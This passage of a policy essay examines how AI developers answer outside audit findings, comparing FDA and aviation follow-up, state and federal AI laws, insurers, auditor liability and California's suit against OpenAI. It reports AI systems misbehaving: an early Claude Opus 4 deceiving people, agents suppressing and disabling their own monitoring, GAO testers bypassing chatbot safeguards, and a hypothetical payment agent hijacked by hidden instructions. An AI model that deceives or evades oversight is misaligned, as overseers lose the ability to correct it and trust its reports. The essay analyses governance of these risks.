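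It is harder to tell whether Apollo Research changed Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 or only confirmed it. Apollo tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic published that advice in its May 2025 system card and released a later version. But Anthropic also wrote that Apollo's results largely matched its own observations, and that it had since mitigated the underlying problem.

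In a third case, OpenAI says it made repairs after researchers from METR and Redwood tested its monitoring. Those repairs were still unverified when the researchers published their summary.

A security flaw is about the easiest kind of finding to act on. The tester can demonstrate it, an engineer can fix it without retraining the model, and both can check whether the attack still works. A finding that a model sometimes deceives its users can't be fixed this way. Developers may not know the cause, and further training could teach the model to hide the behaviour. A deadline of a few days would make sense for a security flaw but could do damage if applied to a finding of deception.

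### How other industries follow up

Brundage and colleagues observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. One difference is what happens after an inspection. When US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators find problems at a medicines factory, they follow a routine that an AI auditor could copy. The last column of this table applies that routine to Larkfield, the invented developer whose bioweapon filters didn't cover traffic from one reseller.

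| Step | Medicines factory | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Investigators hand managers a written list of observations when the inspection ends | The auditor reports that the reseller's traffic bypasses the filters |
| Response | The company has 15 business days to reply if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before taking further action | Larkfield accepts or disputes the finding within 15 business days |
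| Deadline | The company gives dates for its repairs | Larkfield turns the filters on within 30 days or cuts the reseller off |
| Re-inspection | Investigators return to check the repairs | The auditor sends new test requests through the reseller |
| Publication | The FDA publishes its warning letters, and a close-out letter once it is satisfied | The auditor's public page changes from "open" to "fixed and checked" |

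The re-inspection can be much smaller than the original audit. If the filters are still off, every test request will get through. If they are on and each request has an independent 95% chance of being blocked, the chance that five requests all get through is about three in ten million. Five requests are enough to tell whether the filters are on, though the auditor would need hundreds to confirm the 95% figure. The requests should be new, because Larkfield could otherwise pass by blocking the exact wording that got through before.

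FDA inspectors get answers partly because the agency can refuse to approve new products, block imports, and ask a court to seize medicines or stop production.

Aviation has a gentler arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. However, the US transport secretary must by law reply formally within 90 days to each recommendation the Board sends, and the Board publishes its verdict on the reply, using labels such as "Open—Unacceptable Response". A similar rule for AI would take little work, and it would make the Belfer Center's count much easier to interpret, because every finding would be paired with a fix, a rebuttal or a visible refusal.

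MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress. Investigators bypassed each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information useful for an attack involving either a bomb or the electrical grid. All four developers replied in writing, and GAO answered them. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many requests, and GAO replied that the chatbot had still provided usable information in the end.

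Readers of such an exchange can judge the objections. But GAO doesn't regulate AI companies. A federal agency has 180 days to report to Congress on what it has done about GAO's recommendations, and these developers have no such duty. The detailed findings also don't name the platforms, so a customer can't tell which platform gave which answer, or check later whether the company fixed the problem.

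### Who can compel a response

Few current rules deal directly with adverse findings by outside reviewers. Most require developers to publish information or report incidents.

| Rule | Outside check it requires | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | State officials can look into companies' claims | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
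| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance with the law's safeguards | Independent auditors | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | External evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Independent evaluators, or the EU's AI Office | In force; signing the code is voluntary |
| White House accord | An assessment of safety practices | An external auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
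| FRONTIER Act | Continuing assessment of the largest developers | Organisations with a federal licence | A bill in committee |

**California's** SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. An adverse finding by a reviewer has no automatic consequence, but if it shows that the developer broke the law, for instance by departing from its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

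Ziosi and her co-writers think California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They know the field firsthand. One has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI, and a third contributor works for the state's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports.

**New York** requires similar disclosures. Its new office will be part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners are used to sending firms a list of problems and later checking whether they have been fixed. That experience may be as useful as the text of the law.

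Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. The auditors will check whether developers keep their own promises, even if those promises are modest. Broadband Breakfast cites a reporter's account that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the Illinois and New York laws before they passed. The companies' knowledge may have made the rules more workable, but they also had an interest in keeping the rules light.

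California passed two further laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that deal with AI auditors and include a register of them. Buyers can use a register to see who offers audits, and it gives people somewhere to complain. Accreditation goes further, because an accreditor tests an auditor's competence before it can work and can stop it from working later. Neither is enough without checks on the audits, since the Gujarat auditors who passed so many polluting factories all held valid certificates.

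The **European Union** has the strongest powers in force. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

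The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties, also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They warn that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. Because the code leaves this open, a developer that gives evaluators two days with a filtered model can claim to have met the requirement, and is also less likely to receive a finding it has to answer.

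Executives of six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to NPR, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Nothing happens automatically if the auditor objects. The promise may still have some effect. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord. A public promise can also gain legal force indirectly, because consumer protection law lets a state sue a company for misleading statements about its own conduct.

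### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would combine outside assessment with penalties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Each very large developer would have to hire one to continually assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that opt in could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

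PolicyRisk reads the bill as defining a developer as "very large" if it has had at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. A company that only just qualifies takes in about $4.6 million a day, and the maximum penalty for one violation would be more than a fifth of that. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and would lose less than 1% of it. The largest developers might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to delay a release.

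A power to order repairs would fill that gap. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revisions would also expand independent verification and set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

People disagree more about how hard it should be to stop a developer altogether. Rob Wiblin describes a leaked draft bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating quietly (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). By his account, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and a stop order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin, an open critic who wants more public pressure on AI companies, objects that the government would hardly ever meet these conditions. A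 defender could answer that stopping a company's work is drastic, and that a government could misuse the power against a firm it disliked. Those concerns apply much less to an order to turn on a filter, and most reviewers' findings call for a remedy on that scale.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois's first audits aren't due until 2028, so a federal law passed in 2027 could cancel them before anyone had carried one out. Trahan's revisions would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

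The industry argues that companies need a single rulebook because they can't easily follow fifty. At a December debate, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern matters less for audits than for most rules, because the bill requires audits only of companies with billions in revenue. Developers would still benefit if one audit could satisfy every state, and the states could agree to that without reducing what the audit covers.

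None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two actions, both on July 23, when Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill and the House referred it to committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revisions. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that it isn't yet clear what form their work on AI will take.

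### Insurers, customers and investors

Private companies can also put pressure on a developer, and an insurer can do so without a contract with the developer. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies that use the same AI agent to pay invoices. If an audit finds that hidden instructions can hijack the agent, the insurer can tell its customers that cover for unsupervised payments will end in 60 days unless the developer fixes the flaw and the auditor confirms the fix. The developer will then hear from 500 customers with the same deadline. Insurers have worked in a similar way since the nineteenth century, when the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured.

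This depends on an insurance market that hardly exists for the gravest risks. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification would give them one. The problem is somewhat circular, because developers have less reason to pay for deep audits until insurers ask for them. Requiring audits by law would solve this, which is part of their case for the FRONTIER Act.

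Insurance also works badly for losses larger than the insurer can pay. A company with $2 billion to pay claims is ruined by a $2 billion loss or a $200 billion one, so it has no financial reason to treat the larger loss as worse. Its inspectors will focus more on risks like invoice fraud than on pandemics.

**Customers** can put the same conditions in their contracts. A bank's contract could require its AI supplier to report any significant audit finding within ten days, and let the bank cancel without penalty if the supplier misses the deadline for fixing it. Small customers have to accept standard terms, but governments don't. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act would not affect state procurement. Even if a state could no longer require audits by law, it could still refuse to buy from an unaudited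 developer.

**Investors** have influence mainly when a company needs their money. They can make an audit a condition of a funding round. A company that sells shares to the public must also disclose risks that matter to buyers, which could include a serious finding it hasn't resolved. But investors share the company's interests, and fixing a flaw that mostly endangers outsiders may cost shareholders more than it saves them, unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for the harm.

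### When the auditor is wrong

If an auditor passes an unsafe system, people who relied on the report may suffer losses, but they may not all be able to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an accountant who audits carelessly is generally liable only to the client. Other people can recover for a negligent misstatement if the auditor intended the report for them. If courts treated AI audits the same way, an insurer named in the report as an intended user might have a claim, but a hospital that found the report online probably wouldn't. Auditors should therefore state whom a report is for, and readers should check whether that includes them.

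Too much liability would drive auditors away. In the earlier example, an AAL-1 audit cost $450,000 and a false claim could cost the insurer $40 million. A 1% chance of paying for that loss would cost the auditor $400,000 on average, which is most of the fee. The auditor would have to charge more, buy insurance of its own, or fill the report with so many qualifications that nobody could rely on it. A non-profit with 14 staff couldn't pay $40 million, so holding it liable would recover little of the loss.

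An auditor can also be sued for wrongly reporting a dangerous flaw. The developer may lose sales, and it is a rich company with a contract to sue under, whereas readers misled by a clean report are scattered and often have no claim. An auditor who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore lean towards leniency. Lawmakers could correct this by protecting auditors who report adverse findings in good faith and by making auditors liable to named users for careless clean reports, up to a fixed multiple of the fee. With a cap of ten times the fee, the auditor in the example would risk $4.5 million, an amount it could insure.

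### California's suit against OpenAI

Developers face a different danger: their own disclosures can become evidence. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are general legal claims that long predate frontier AI.

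OpenAI supplied some of the most damaging material. The complaint says the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. Bonta also uses the company's publications, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, OpenAI had reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. CBS News adds that Bonta noted OpenAI's warnings, over nearly a decade, about cyberattacks that use AI.

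Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of the violations. OpenAI replies that it has been open about the incident, that every major developer has found the same problem, and that the suit singles it out. No court has ruled on these claims.

The state wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. Counting each of 80 incidents once would give $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting every Californian reached by a misleading statement would give $2.5 billion if there were one million of them. The order to change would probably matter more for safety than the money, because a court can supervise how a company carries it out.

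A suit like this can also push a developer to act on a reviewer's findings. In a separate case about harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Once a reviewer has warned a developer in writing about a danger, the developer can't easily claim later that it didn't know, so it has a strong legal reason to fix the problem, or at least to write down why it disagreed.

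### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

By the same reasoning, developers have reason not to want reviewers' findings. A company that expects every finding to appear in a plaintiff's complaint may commission fewer reviews, ask its lawyers to run them so that it can claim legal privilege over the results, or tell staff to put less in writing. Lawsuits add to the disadvantages of disclosure, which are greatest for the developers that searched their records most thoroughly.

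Penalties for silence can outweigh a developer's financial incentive to hide an incident. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost $20 million in lawsuits. Hiding it would cost $30 million if it came out, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will. Hiding it then costs $6 million on average, so a company that considers only money will hide it. With a fine of $1 million for each day of silence, an incident that came out after 150 days would cost $180 million. The average cost of hiding it rises to $36 million, and disclosure becomes cheaper. But the fine also gives the developer a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law requires a search.

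Lawmakers can also make disclosure less risky for developers, as US aviation regulators do for pilots. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not covered. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for incidents that developers report promptly, while leaving them fully liable for harm to others and for misleading the public. The comparison is imperfect, because one pilot's mistake rarely affects thousands of people, and victims of a large AI incident would object to any arrangement that protected the company.

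In California, as in the federal courts, a plaintiff can't use the repairs a company made after an accident to prove that it had been negligent before. This removes one deterrent to fixing problems, because a developer can tighten its monitoring without conceding that the old system was careless. But the rule generally doesn't protect a report that explains what went wrong. Lawmakers could extend it to reports that a developer gives an approved reviewer, provided that the underlying logs stay available to a court, so that a company can't hide a damaging fact by mentioning it to its auditor.

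Bonta's claim of deception also gives developers a reason to be candid. It relies on the difference between what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards and what its agents did. It would have been much harder to accuse a developer of deceiving anyone about its monitoring if it had said from the start that the monitoring missed up to a quarter of agent traffic. But a company can also protect itself by promising less. If lawyers cut every firm commitment from its safety framework, the company will face fewer claims of deception, and an Illinois auditor will have little left to check. Rules that set a minimum content for these frameworks would limit how much companies could cut.

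There is little evidence yet about which effect is stronger. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued, but had negotiated them beforehand. Better evidence will come from how much OpenAI lets the assessors publish, and from whether other developers keep reporting incidents that nobody else has noticed.
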